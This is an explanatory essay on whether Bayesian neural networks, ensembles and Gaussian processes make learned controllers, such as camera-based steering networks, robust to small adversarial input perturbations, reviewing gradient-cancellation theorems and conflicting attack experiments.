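# Does Uncertainty-Aware Modelling Make Learned Controllers Robust to Small Input Perturbations?

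## What does the claim say, and by what routes could uncertainty help?

A learned controller is a system trained from data to map observations to actions, such as camera images to steering angles or joint positions to motor torques. Many learn by trial and error, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists games, robotics, driving and energy management among the uses of this kind. Most learned controllers contain neural networks, and a change to the input too small for a person to notice can completely change a neural network's output. The result is a wrong label in an image classifier and a wrong action in a controller, where the action also changes what the controller observes next.

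One proposed remedy is to build the controller on a model that represents its own uncertainty. The strong claim is that such models inherently resist small harmful input changes, without being specially trained against them. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) makes the most influential argument for this claim, and *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) disputes that paper's experiments. Both papers concern image classifiers. A weaker claim is that uncertainty gives the controller's designer information to act on, which could be true even if the strong claim is false.

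### A network that steers

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at NVIDIA to steer a car from a single front-facing camera. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and minimised the mean squared error between the network's steering commands and the drivers'. Because good driving contains few examples of recovery from mistakes, they added images shifted or rotated away from the lane centre, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

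In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) built an uncertainty-aware controller in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network takes 64 by 48 pixel greyscale images and returns a steering angle. All of its training images show the simulator's "clear noon" weather.

Both networks are policies, functions that give an action for each observation. The alternative is to plan with a dynamics model, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. A planner for the same car would estimate position and speed from the image, then use the dynamics model to predict the path for each of several candidate steering sequences. It would carry out the first step of the sequence with the best path and start again with the next image. A false reading directly corrupts a policy's action,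 whereas it makes a planner start its predictions from the wrong state. Any errors in the dynamics model then accumulate along the predicted path.

In both designs the action affects the next observation. In the simulator that Bojarski and colleagues used, a vehicle model updates the car's position after each steering command, and the simulator shifts the next recorded frame to match. At 30 frames a second, one bad command may do no harm, but a slight bias that persists can take the car out of its lane.

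### Random noise and the worst case

Let $x$ be the camera image, written as a list of pixel values. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is a change that moves no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. This measure of size, the max norm, is the most common of several. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) ties $\varepsilon$ to the precision of the sensor. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Researchers often allow much larger changes, and the same paper uses a quarter of the full range on images of handwritten digits.

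The effect of a perturbation of a given size depends on its direction. Suppose the steering output were a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixels, with every weight of the same magnitude $m$. If each pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the output, the output changes by $3072\,\varepsilon m$. If each direction is random instead, most of the changes cancel and the output typically changes by about $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon m$, or $55\,\varepsilon m$. The first perturbation therefore has about 55 times the effect of the second, although they are the same size. Real networks are not weighted sums, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the view that near-linearity explains their vulnerability, arguing that networks are less linear along the attacker's direction than along random ones. The arithmetic still shows why a controller that tolerates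 camera noise may have no defence against a deliberately chosen perturbation.

An adversarial perturbation is the change, within the limit $\varepsilon$, that does the most harm. Harm here means the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct output; for steering, $L$ might be the squared gap between the network's angle and a competent driver's. A gradient-based attack searches for the perturbation by following the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full step:

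$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. After every step the operation $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the permitted range around the original:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat both formulas as attempts to solve the same maximisation problem, and PGD as the better one. They also insist that any claim of robustness specify which perturbations are permitted. Classifiers are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack of a given size.

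Neither method is certain to find the worst case, so a failed attack has two possible explanations. There may be no harmful perturbation within $\varepsilon$, or the attack may have missed a harmful image nearby because the gradient was zero or erratic at the points where the attack evaluated it. The second case, in which a vulnerable model looks robust, is called gradient masking.

### Where a model's uncertainty comes from

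*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however much data is collected. For example, glare that hides the lane markings leaves the right steering angle in doubt. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or a limited model, and more data could reduce it. A network trained only on driving at clear noon should have a lot of epistemic uncertainty in the rain.

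To measure the epistemic part, one needs several models that all fit the training data and might disagree elsewhere. Suppose that $T$ such networks each return a steering angle $\hat y_t$ and an estimate $\hat\sigma_t^2$ of the noise. Kendall and Gal approximate the total variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

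If two networks return −0.3 and two return +0.3, all with negligible noise, the total variance is 0.09, all of it epistemic. If all four return 0 with a noise variance of 0.09, the total is the same, but it comes entirely from noise in the data.

The methods differ in where they get the several models. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data; the outcome, the posterior, gives most probability to weights that explain the data well. A prediction averages over the posterior. No formula gives the posterior of a neural network exactly, so practitioners approximate it:

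- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of the weights that approach the exact posterior as the run lengthens, at a cost that rules out large networks.
- Variational inference (VI) fits a simple distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, as closely as it can to the posterior. It is cheaper and can miss much of the posterior's shape.
- Monte Carlo dropout keeps randomly switching off units of an ordinary network at prediction time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this amounts to a form of variational inference. One runs the same image through the network many times and takes the mean and spread of the answers.

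Michelmore and colleagues tried all three on their steering network, but only in its last layers. The layers that process the pixels kept fixed weights. A model can therefore be called Bayesian and still not represent any uncertainty about its image processing, which is the part an attacker exploits.

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without computing a posterior. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five networks on the same data from different random starting weights and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. An optional step also trains each network on FGSM-perturbed copies of the data. If an experimenter includes that step, any resistance to attack may come more from it than from the ensemble.

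A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions rather than weights. Its covariance function gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs, and for regression the posterior has a closed form. BNNs converge to GPs as their width grows, so theorists often use one to study the other.

The usual test of a model's uncertainty, whatever method produces it, is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example that, of all the inputs to which a model assigns a label with probability 0.3, about 30% should have that label. For a continuous output such as a steering angle, *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check that compares quantiles, so that about 90% of the true angles should fall below the predicted 90% quantile. Both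 checks average over a particular set of inputs. A controller with perfectly calibrated 99% intervals still misses on about 100 frames in 10,000, and an attacker tries to create more frames like those. The maximum calibration error in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) measures the error for the worst group of predictions, but that error is still an average over the group.

### Averaging, warning and margin

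Arguments that uncertainty brings robustness tend to run together three mechanisms with little in common.

One route is averaging the outputs of several networks. If each network has its own quirks, a perturbation that exploits the quirks of one may have little effect on the mean of many. Goodfellow and colleagues listed this among the hypotheses they set out to test, and Carbone and colleagues argue that for an idealised BNN the attacker's gradient cancels completely. Averaging helps less the more alike the networks are, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the gradients have equal length and point in unrelated directions, averaging five networks shrinks the gradient to about 45% of that length, and averaging a hundred shrinks it to 10%. If they all point the same way, it does not shrink at all. There is reason to expect considerable overlap, since the same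 adversarial image often fools networks trained on different data. A small gradient at $x$ is also weak evidence about the output some distance away, so cancellation could make the controller safer or could merely stop a gradient-based attack from finding perturbations that would still work.

For a controller, averaging has a cost of its own. Michelmore and colleagues describe a car that finds an obstacle ahead and could pass it on either side. If half of the probability favours left and half favours right, the mean steers straight at the obstacle. (Their own controller takes the most probable angle instead.)

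Uncertainty can also serve as a warning that triggers a fallback. This can help even if the controller's actions remain fragile, provided that the model's uncertainty rises when the input is bad. Michelmore and colleagues sample networks from the posterior and compute the share whose steering lies within a set tolerance of the chosen angle. If the share drops below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator; below 0.6, it brakes and asks the operator to take over. Another alarm slows the car when the share is adequate but the mutual information, a measure of how much the sampled networks disagree, exceeds 0.45. Raising the share thresholds makes the car safer but causes more interruptions.

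An attacker who knows about the alarm can target it, either by finding an image on which the networks agree on a wrong angle or by triggering the alarm on good images until the car will not drive. The fallback must also be safe, and braking hard in fast traffic may not be.

The last mechanism is a safety margin, which applies mainly to planners. Suppose two paths past a parked car each have a predicted clearance of 0.5 metres, but the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.1 metres for the first and 0.4 for the second. A planner that uses only the predicted clearance rates them equally. One that subtracts two standard deviations gets 0.3 metres and −0.3 metres, and takes the first path. Similarly, if a position reading may be wrong by some amount, the planner can choose an action that is safe for every true position within that amount. This protection depends on the stated uncertainty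 being wide enough to cover what the attacker can do, not on averaging away the attacker's gradient or detecting the attack. The margin also makes the car drive more slowly or cautiously.

### Small changes and unfamiliar inputs

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a source other than the one that produced the training data. This is different from the size of a perturbation, which measures how far an input is from one particular image. For a car trained at clear noon, an image taken through a rain-covered lens is OOD. So is the picture of a forest with no road that Bojarski and colleagues fed to their network to see how its early layers responded. Neither is a small perturbation, since nearly every pixel may differ widely from any training image. A flicker of one grey level that the camera produces every day is a small change but is not OOD.

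An adversarially perturbed image can also be out-of-distribution (OOD). Of all possible arrangements of 3,072 pixels, those that a camera on a road can produce form only a thin sheet, called the data manifold. An adversarial perturbation usually adds a fine pattern that no road scene would produce, which moves the image a very short distance off the sheet. The image is then strictly OOD but still looks like an ordinary frame.

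People often justify epistemic uncertainty by its growth far from the training data. That growth is a reason to hope for a warning in unfamiliar conditions such as rain. It is a much weaker reason to hope for one after a small adversarial change, because the changed input may still be close to the training data, and the uncertainty would have to rise steeply just off the data manifold. Success on one problem therefore does not establish success on the other. Schott and colleagues also distinguish perturbed inputs from altered dynamics, such as a road with less grip than the simulator had, where the observations may be accurate but the same action has different consequences.

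### What would count as evidence

A fair test compares a controller that represents uncertainty with one that doesn't. Both should have the same architecture and training data and drive about equally well on clean images. The attack's $\varepsilon$ must be reported, and the attack must target the averaged prediction that drives the car and try to evade any alarm. The test should include attacks that use no gradients alongside FGSM and PGD, to expose gradient masking. It should also measure how well the car performs its driving task, because a controller can avoid leaving its lane by braking at every frame.

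The measurement has to cover whole drives. Michelmore and colleagues define probabilistic safety as the probability that the car stays within a safe set of states over a fixed period, and they estimate it by repeated simulation. By the bound they use, 738 simulated drives are enough to put the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, but only for the conditions simulated. To support a claim about worst-case changes, the drives must include an attacker that perturbs each frame as the car responds to the last. Experiments on single images can still provide evidence about averaging and warning, because both depend on the model's output for a single input. They cannot test margin, which exists only where a controller chooses between courses of action.

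## Why would averaging over many models cancel an attacker's gradient?

Carbone and colleagues argue that the attacker's gradient cancels in an idealised BNN even if every network in the average is easy to attack on its own. The same six researchers closed a gap in that argument, for a narrower class of problems, in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025). Their proof covers the slope of the averaged output at real inputs. It does not cover how far the output moves when the input changes by a finite amount, which determines whether a car stays in its lane.

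Suppose a camera has only two pixels, which always have the same brightness, so every real image lies on a diagonal line in the plane. Let $s$ be an image's position along the line and $t$ its distance from the line, and let the correct steering angle be $s$. One network computes $s + 2t$ and another computes $s - 2t$. Both steer perfectly on every real image, where $t = 0$. Moving an image 0.1 off the line changes either network's output by 0.2. The average of the two outputs is $s$, so moving an image perpendicular to the line doesn't change it.

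### What remains after a perfect fit

Carbone and colleagues start with networks that are wide enough to represent any function the task requires and have been trained to convergence on unlimited data. They cite earlier results showing that such networks reach zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The networks therefore agree on all real images and can disagree only off the manifold.

If the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold of real images, it does not change as an image moves along the manifold, so any nonzero gradient must be orthogonal to it. If real images filled the whole input space around some image, no orthogonal direction would exist there, and a gradient-based attack within that region would fail. Vulnerability to these attacks therefore requires data with fewer dimensions than the input, though a network can still be safe at many points of such a manifold.

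Stating this in terms of the loss causes a problem, because both papers treat a non-zero orthogonal loss gradient as possible at zero loss. It is impossible for any smooth, non-negative loss with the label held fixed, because zero is the lowest value the loss can take and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. For example, squared error is $(f - y)^2$, where $f$ is the network's output, and its gradient is $2(f - y)\nabla_x f$. When the error is zero, this gradient is zero in every direction, both along the manifold and off it, whether or not the network is Bayesian.

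A flat loss does not mean the network is robust, either. For the network that computes $s + 2t$, the loss near the line is $4t^2$. Its slope at $t = 0$ is zero, yet the steering error grows by 2 for every unit of $t$. The flatness also disappears as soon as the fit is imperfect. If the same network is wrong by 0.001 on a real image, the loss gradient across the line is 0.004, which is tiny, but FGSM uses only its sign. Robustness therefore depends on $\nabla_x f$, the sensitivity of the output itself. The rest of the argument still holds when applied to the output instead of the loss.

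### Opposite networks and the weight they carry

The next step is to pair each fitted network with a partner that has the same outputs on all real data but the opposite slope off the manifold at the image under attack. To construct the partner, Carbone and colleagues add a small, smooth bump to the network's output that changes this slope from $v$ to $-v$. The bump is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around the image. A wide enough network can represent the new function too, so some other setting of the weights produces the partner. A different image may need a different partner.

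They then assume an uninformative prior, such as a uniform distribution or a very wide Gaussian. With such a prior, networks that fit the data equally well have the same posterior density, and they conclude from this that the opposite slopes cancel.

This does not follow, because equal density at two points does not mean equal probability for two groups. Suppose weight settings with slope $+2$ have 70% of the posterior probability and settings with slope $-2$ have 30%. Every network may still have an opposite partner of the same density, but the mean slope is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$. The bump construction shows that partners exist, but not how many there are. A uniform prior over weights does not help, because it is not uniform over functions. A function with a bump at one particular image may need an unusual combination of weights.

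Bortolussi and colleagues describe the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture and note that averaging over an arbitrary distribution would not produce it. For the slopes to cancel, the weight settings with a given slope must have the same total probability as those with the opposite slope.

### The proof through Gaussian processes

To establish equal weight, Bortolussi and colleagues work with GPs, where the posterior mean has a formula. They assume the following:

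- The data manifold is a linear subspace, meaning that it is flat and passes through the origin.
- The covariance function, or kernel, depends on two images only through their dot product or through the distance between them.
- For the extension to BNNs, the network is infinitely wide, its weights have independent Gaussian priors, and the prediction averages over the exact posterior.

Given $N$ training images $x_i$ with target outputs $y_i$, the posterior mean at an image $x$ is

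$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = \big(K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y$$

Here $K(X,X)$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training images and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$, so the slope of the mean comes entirely from the kernel values. Let $v$ be a direction orthogonal to the subspace. For a kernel of the form $g(x \cdot x_i)$, the slope in that direction is

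$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

It is zero because every training image lies in the subspace and $v$ is at right angles to all of them. For a kernel that depends on squared distance, the slope is proportional to $v \cdot (x - x_i)$, which is zero for the same reason. (The theorem as printed also allows other powers of the coordinate differences, but the terms cancel in general only for squares.)

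The kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected BNN depends on $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x_i$ and $x_i \cdot x_i$. Its slope along $v$ is a combination of $v \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x_i$, which are both zero when $x$ is a real image. The result also holds for classification, because the mean of the function behind the class probabilities has the same form with different coefficients. It holds for any number of training images; unlimited data was needed only to make the loss zero along the manifold.

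The cancellation comes from a symmetry that does not require infinite width. Suppose a fully connected network's first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. Reversing the part of each first-layer weight vector that is orthogonal to the data subspace does not change the outputs on real images, because real images have no component in that direction. It also leaves the prior density unchanged, because the density depends only on the vector's length. Every region of weight space therefore has a mirror image with the opposite orthogonal slope and, unlike in the bump construction, exactly the same posterior probability.

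### How much depends on flat data

Real images satisfy the flatness assumption only roughly. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 153 directions hold the same share. Images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so the cancellation there is not exact, and the theorem covers only directions in which no image has any component.

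The subspace must also pass through the origin if the kernel uses dot products. Suppose a sensor fault makes one pixel fully white in every training image. The data still lie in a flat set, but the network can use the white pixel as a constant input, and its average output can depend strongly on that pixel. A pixel that is always black does not cause this problem.

The data manifold may also be curved. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect approximate cancellation, because under many kernels only nearby training images influence a prediction, and the manifold is nearly flat over short distances. Data on a circle of radius $r$ show how good the approximation is. With a Gaussian kernel of length-scale $\ell$, the kernel value for a training point at distance $a$ changes at a relative rate of $a^2/(2r\ell^2)$ as the input moves off the circle. If the radius is ten length-scales, a point one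 length-scale away contributes a change of only 5% per length-scale. Image data can curve much more sharply. For example, when a single bright dot crosses a dark image one pixel at a time, its path through image space turns by 120 degrees at every step.

Steering networks usually contain convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over the image. Bortolussi and colleagues say that the result extends to convolutional networks. The extension is safe for pixels that are always black, but it does not hold for every subspace, because the filters may weight the pixels unequally. With weights $c_j$, the sum that has to vanish becomes $\sum_j c_j v_j x_{ij}$, where $j$ runs over the pixels. In the two-pixel example, with $v$ proportional to $(1, -1)$, a real image $(1, 1)$ and weights 2 and 1, the sum is proportional to 1 instead of 0.

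### How the output changes over a finite distance

An attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves the image some way off the manifold, and how much the output changes over that distance depends on the kernel. Take

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length-scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two images must be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. This kernel is relevant to BNNs, since a network with one hidden layer of sine units converges to it as the width grows, as Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, point out.

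Let the training images lie on a line, and move a test image a distance $t$ straight off it. The squared distance to every training image grows by the same amount, $t^2$. Every kernel value therefore shrinks by the same factor, $\exp(-t^2/2\ell^2)$, and so does the posterior mean. If the prior variance is 1 and the variance on the line is close to zero, the standard deviation at distance $t$ is $\sqrt{1 - \exp(-t^2/\ell^2)}$. For a controller that steers at 0.3 on the real image, the numbers are:

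| Distance off the line | Factor on the mean | Steering command | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.300 | about 0 |
| 0.1ℓ | 0.995 | 0.299 | 0.10 |
| 0.3ℓ | 0.956 | 0.287 | 0.29 |
| ℓ | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.80 |
| 2ℓ | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.99 |

The factor is always positive, so the output never changes sign, and a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign stays correct at every distance. A steering controller also depends on the size of the output. At a distance of one length-scale, its command has shrunk by 39%, which could take the car out of its lane in a bend. A theorem that protects decisions between classes therefore gives less protection when the output is a continuous action.

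In the table, the standard deviation grows in proportion to $t$ at small distances, while the loss of steering grows only in proportion to $t^2$. In this ideal case, the warning mechanism could therefore sound an alarm before the command had changed much.

Whether an attack counts as a small step depends on the length-scale $\ell$. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image a straight-line distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. If the whole movement is off the manifold, the command shrinks by 0.5% when $\ell$ is 28 and by 39% when $\ell$ is 2.8. An attacker can also avoid starting where the slope is zero by beginning a PGD search at a random point within the permitted range, away from the line, where the slope is nonzero.

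Other kernels behave differently. If the kernel depends only on the dot product between the two images, moving off the subspace doesn't change the average prediction, however far one goes. With the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, the average can grow instead of shrinking. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using pixels that are black in every training image, such as those in the corners of MNIST digits. The weights on those pixels never affect the fit, so their posterior is identical to their prior. If a unit receives a total input of 1 from the other pixels and has a standard Gaussian weight on a corner pixel, raising that pixel from 0 to 1 raises the unit's average output from 1 to 1.08, and raising it to 2 brings the average to 1.40. The slope of the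 average output with respect to the corner pixel is still zero when that pixel is 0.

Izmailov and colleagues compare this with maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which picks the single most probable setting of the weights. With a Gaussian prior, this is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty drives the weights on the dead pixels to zero, so the network ignores those pixels. On the kind of data the theorem covers, a single network trained this way therefore has no orthogonal slope, and its output stays the same however far the input moves in the orthogonal directions. A BNN also has no orthogonal slope on average, but its output can still change at larger distances.

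Any comparison with a BNN therefore depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network. Melamed and colleagues explain the vulnerability of ordinary networks in the linear case by analysing two-layer ReLU networks in which only the first layer learns. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only in directions present in the training images, so the part orthogonal to those directions keeps its random starting value. With high probability, the orthogonal slope is then at least $\sqrt{ab/2}$, where $a$ is the share of units active for the image and $b$ is the share of input directions that the data leave unused. With half of the units active and 93% of directions unused, roughly as for CIFAR-10, the bound is 0.48.

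A large slope does not prove that a small perturbation changes the label. Melamed and colleagues also prove that such a perturbation does, but only for very narrow networks. Their condition allows about eight hidden units when 2,856 of 3,072 directions are unused. They also show that smaller starting weights or a strong enough weight penalty make the network more robust in the unused directions. If a BNN is more robust than a network trained without either, that does not show that a posterior is necessary.

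### The average is flat, the networks are not

The theorem concerns the mean of the orthogonal slopes. Bortolussi and colleagues remark that the variance of these slopes is generally not zero, so each sampled network can remain vulnerable and only the average is protected. In practice nobody averages over the whole posterior. The attacker's gradient comes from 250 sampled networks in one paper and 50 in the other, and a finite sample leaves some slope.

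The GP with the Gaussian kernel shows how much. Data on the subspace carry no information about the slope off it, so in each orthogonal direction a sampled function keeps the random slope that it had under the prior, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\ell$. If there are $D$ orthogonal directions, the orthogonal gradient of one function has a length of about $\sqrt{D}/\ell$. Averaging $n$ functions reduces it to about

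$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

With 2,856 unused directions and 100 functions, the length is $5.3/\ell$. An attacker who knows those 100 functions can move the image $0.1\ell$ in the worst direction and shift the average output by about 0.53, more than half of the prior standard deviation. The exact posterior mean would change by only 0.5%. Reducing the shift to 0.05 would take more than 11,000 functions. Trained networks need not behave like samples from this GP, so the figures are only illustrative. But they show that a sample size that seems ample for estimating a steering angle can be far too small to cancel a gradient in thousands of directions.

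An attack is harder when the attacker does not know which networks the controller will use, because the leftover slope of one sample of networks is unrelated to that of the next. Sampling new networks for every image would therefore help against an attack prepared on an earlier sample, but it would also add some randomness to the steering.

Bortolussi and colleagues measured the slopes in an experiment with two inputs, where the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ as in the two-pixel camera. They sampled BNNs with one hidden layer by HMC and trained ordinary networks of the same shape. When the BNN assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.4, the largest of the three values they tried, its average slope across the line was 0.056 with 16 hidden units and 0.013 with 512. For ordinary networks it was 0.434 and 0.123, so averaging gave a smaller slope at both widths. Bortolussi and colleagues interpret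 the fall with width as a sign of convergence to the infinite limit. But if the prior is the same for both inputs, the mirror symmetry makes the BNN's exact mean slope zero at every width, so the slope they measured must come from imperfect sampling.

Attack experiments are needed to test whether finite BNNs on real images come close enough to the ideal. Carbone and colleagues and Feng and colleagues ran such experiments and reached opposite conclusions.

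### Changes along the manifold

The theorem does not limit how much the output changes along the data manifold. In the experiment with two inputs, the BNN with 512 hidden units had an average slope of 1.20 along the line, about 90 times its slope across the line. Ordinary training gave an average slope of 1.53 along the line. Neither slope is a defect, because the correct output also changes along the line.

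A controller needs this sensitivity because the steering must change when the car drifts left and the image changes. An attacker can exploit it by altering the image to look like a view from further left. Every network in the average then produces steering that suits the altered image but is wrong for the car's actual position. Because the networks all make the same error, averaging cannot remove it, and disagreement between them gives no warning.

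Even a change to a single sensor usually has a part that lies along the manifold. In the two-pixel camera, raising one pixel by 0.1 moves the image 0.07 across the line and 0.07 along it. Only the movement along the line changes the average $s$, so the steering is still wrong by 0.07.

The theorem gives some controllers hardly any protection. For example, a controller that balances a pole may read only the pole's angle and its speed of rotation. If every combination of the two can occur, the data fill the input space, so no direction is orthogonal to the data and every false reading looks like a possible true one.

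### Conditions for having no adversarial examples at all

Gal and Smith's approach relies on the model having low confidence rather than on gradients cancelling. They consider a two-class classifier and call a prediction confident if it gives one class a probability above $1 - \gamma$, for example 90%. They define an adversarial example as either an input far from the training data that gets a confident label, or a small change to an input that turns one confident label into the other.

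They prove that an idealised BNN has no such examples if it meets two conditions. First, the model must fit the training data perfectly and share every invariance of the data, so that any transformation that preserves the correct label also preserves the output. Second, the model's epistemic uncertainty must rise quickly away from the training images and their transformed versions. Because the output is continuous, each of these images has a small ball around it within which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the epistemic uncertainty must exceed the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$, which is 0.47 bits when $\gamma = 0.1$.

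It follows that no input can be adversarial. An input inside a ball gets the correct label. An input outside every ball has total uncertainty at least as large as its epistemic uncertainty, so neither class can have a probability above 90% and the prediction is not confident.

The invariance condition ensures that the balls cover the real data. Without it, a model could satisfy the theorem by being uncertain about every new input. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with two concentric spheres in many dimensions, one for each class. Earlier work had found confidently misclassified points on the spheres, and therefore on the data manifold. A model that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others. Invariance therefore covers movement along the manifold, which the cancellation theorem leaves out.

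But the result depends mostly on the definition of an idealised BNN, which comes close to requiring that the model be confident only where it is right. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a BNN exists, and that a GP with an unsuitable kernel may increase its uncertainty too slowly. Carbone and colleagues object that nobody can check the invariance condition without knowing all the symmetries of the data. The result is also not specific to Bayesian models, since Gal and Smith extend it to others that can recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier on learned features.

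The definition of an adversarial example also excludes a perturbed image that gets the wrong label with a probability of 89%. A car that acts on the more probable label would still do the wrong thing, so the theorem protects only a controller that has a safe response to low confidence.

### Whether the average has to be Bayesian

Both papers on cancellation leave open the possibility that averaging over distributions other than a posterior also removes the slope orthogonal to the data manifold. But they rule out the bootstrap, which trains each model on a random resample of the training data. They argue that a resample still lies on the manifold, so the models differ along the manifold but not orthogonally to it.

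For flat data, the analysis by Melamed and colleagues partly supports this argument. Training leaves the orthogonal part of each first-layer weight vector at its starting value, whichever images the resample contains. If all the networks start from the same weights, they keep the same weights in the directions off the data, and averaging cannot cancel them. If each network has its own random start, the mirror symmetry returns. Gradient descent turns mirror-image starting weights into mirror-image trained networks, so the mean orthogonal slope over many random starts is zero. Deep ensembles use different random starts, so in principle they should share this cancellation, but with the usual five networks, much of the slope would remain.

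The experimental evidence that both papers cite against the bootstrap does not test their argument, because the attack moved along the data manifold, where resampling is supposed to make the models differ. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Bekasov and Murray trained logistic regression models, not neural networks, on 1,000 points from two spheres in 500 dimensions. They then searched only the spheres, which form the data manifold, for the point that maximized the probability an average of 1,000 models gave to the wrong class. That probability was 0.961 for the bootstrap, hardly better than the 0.999 for a single MAP model, and 0.558 for samples from the posterior, drawn by a Markov chain method called slice sampling.

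Bekasov and Murray also tested the adversarial points they had found on a fresh set of models made in the same way. With the bootstrap, the probability of the wrong class stayed at 0.957, because the new models shared the weakness of the old ones. With posterior samples, it fell from 0.558 to 0.205, because much of the attack's success had come from quirks of the original 1,000 samples, which the new draw did not repeat.

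## Do Bayesian networks withstand properly conducted attacks?

Carbone and colleagues attacked BNNs that classify images and found that the networks still got almost every image right. Feng and colleagues corrected errors in the attack code, repeated the experiment with larger perturbations, and found that the networks got almost every image wrong. Both groups scored the averaged prediction, so their dispute is about whether averaging protects the networks from attacks, not whether high uncertainty can warn of one.

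### Attacks that failed

In their 2020 experiments, Carbone and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used HMC to sample a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and VI to fit one with three hidden layers of 512 units. They first measured the averaged loss gradient on 1,000 test images from each set. As they averaged over more sampled networks, the components of this gradient shrank and were close to zero at 100 samples, while the gradients of single sampled networks stayed large.

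Because even a tiny gradient can guide FGSM, they also attacked 500 images at ε = 0.1, computing each gradient from 250 posterior samples and running PGD for 15 steps. As a baseline, they randomly moved every pixel up or down by ε. On MNIST, the HMC network classified 96.0% of images correctly under FGSM, 97.0% under PGD and 85.0% under the random changes. On Fashion-MNIST, the VI network scored 83.4% under FGSM, 91.6% under PGD and 74.4% under random changes. The gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy more than random changes did only for VI on MNIST, by about two percentage points.

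Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradient had vanished, leaving the attacks with nothing to follow. They may be right, but the HMC network is less robust than the PGD column suggests. It was wrong on 15% of the images under random changes within ε, so its accuracy against the worst perturbation within ε is at most 85%. PGD missed perturbations that random guessing found, which is a sign of gradient masking.

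That experiment included no ordinary network. Carbone and colleagues compared Bayesian networks with ordinary ones in a study of more than 1,000 networks, measuring how far FGSM shifted the predicted class probabilities. More accurate ordinary networks were less robust. Among networks sampled by HMC, accuracy and robustness rose together, and wider networks were more robust. More accurate VI networks tended to be less robust, as with ordinary training. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that VI often understates uncertainty, which would make a VI network behave much like a single ordinary one.

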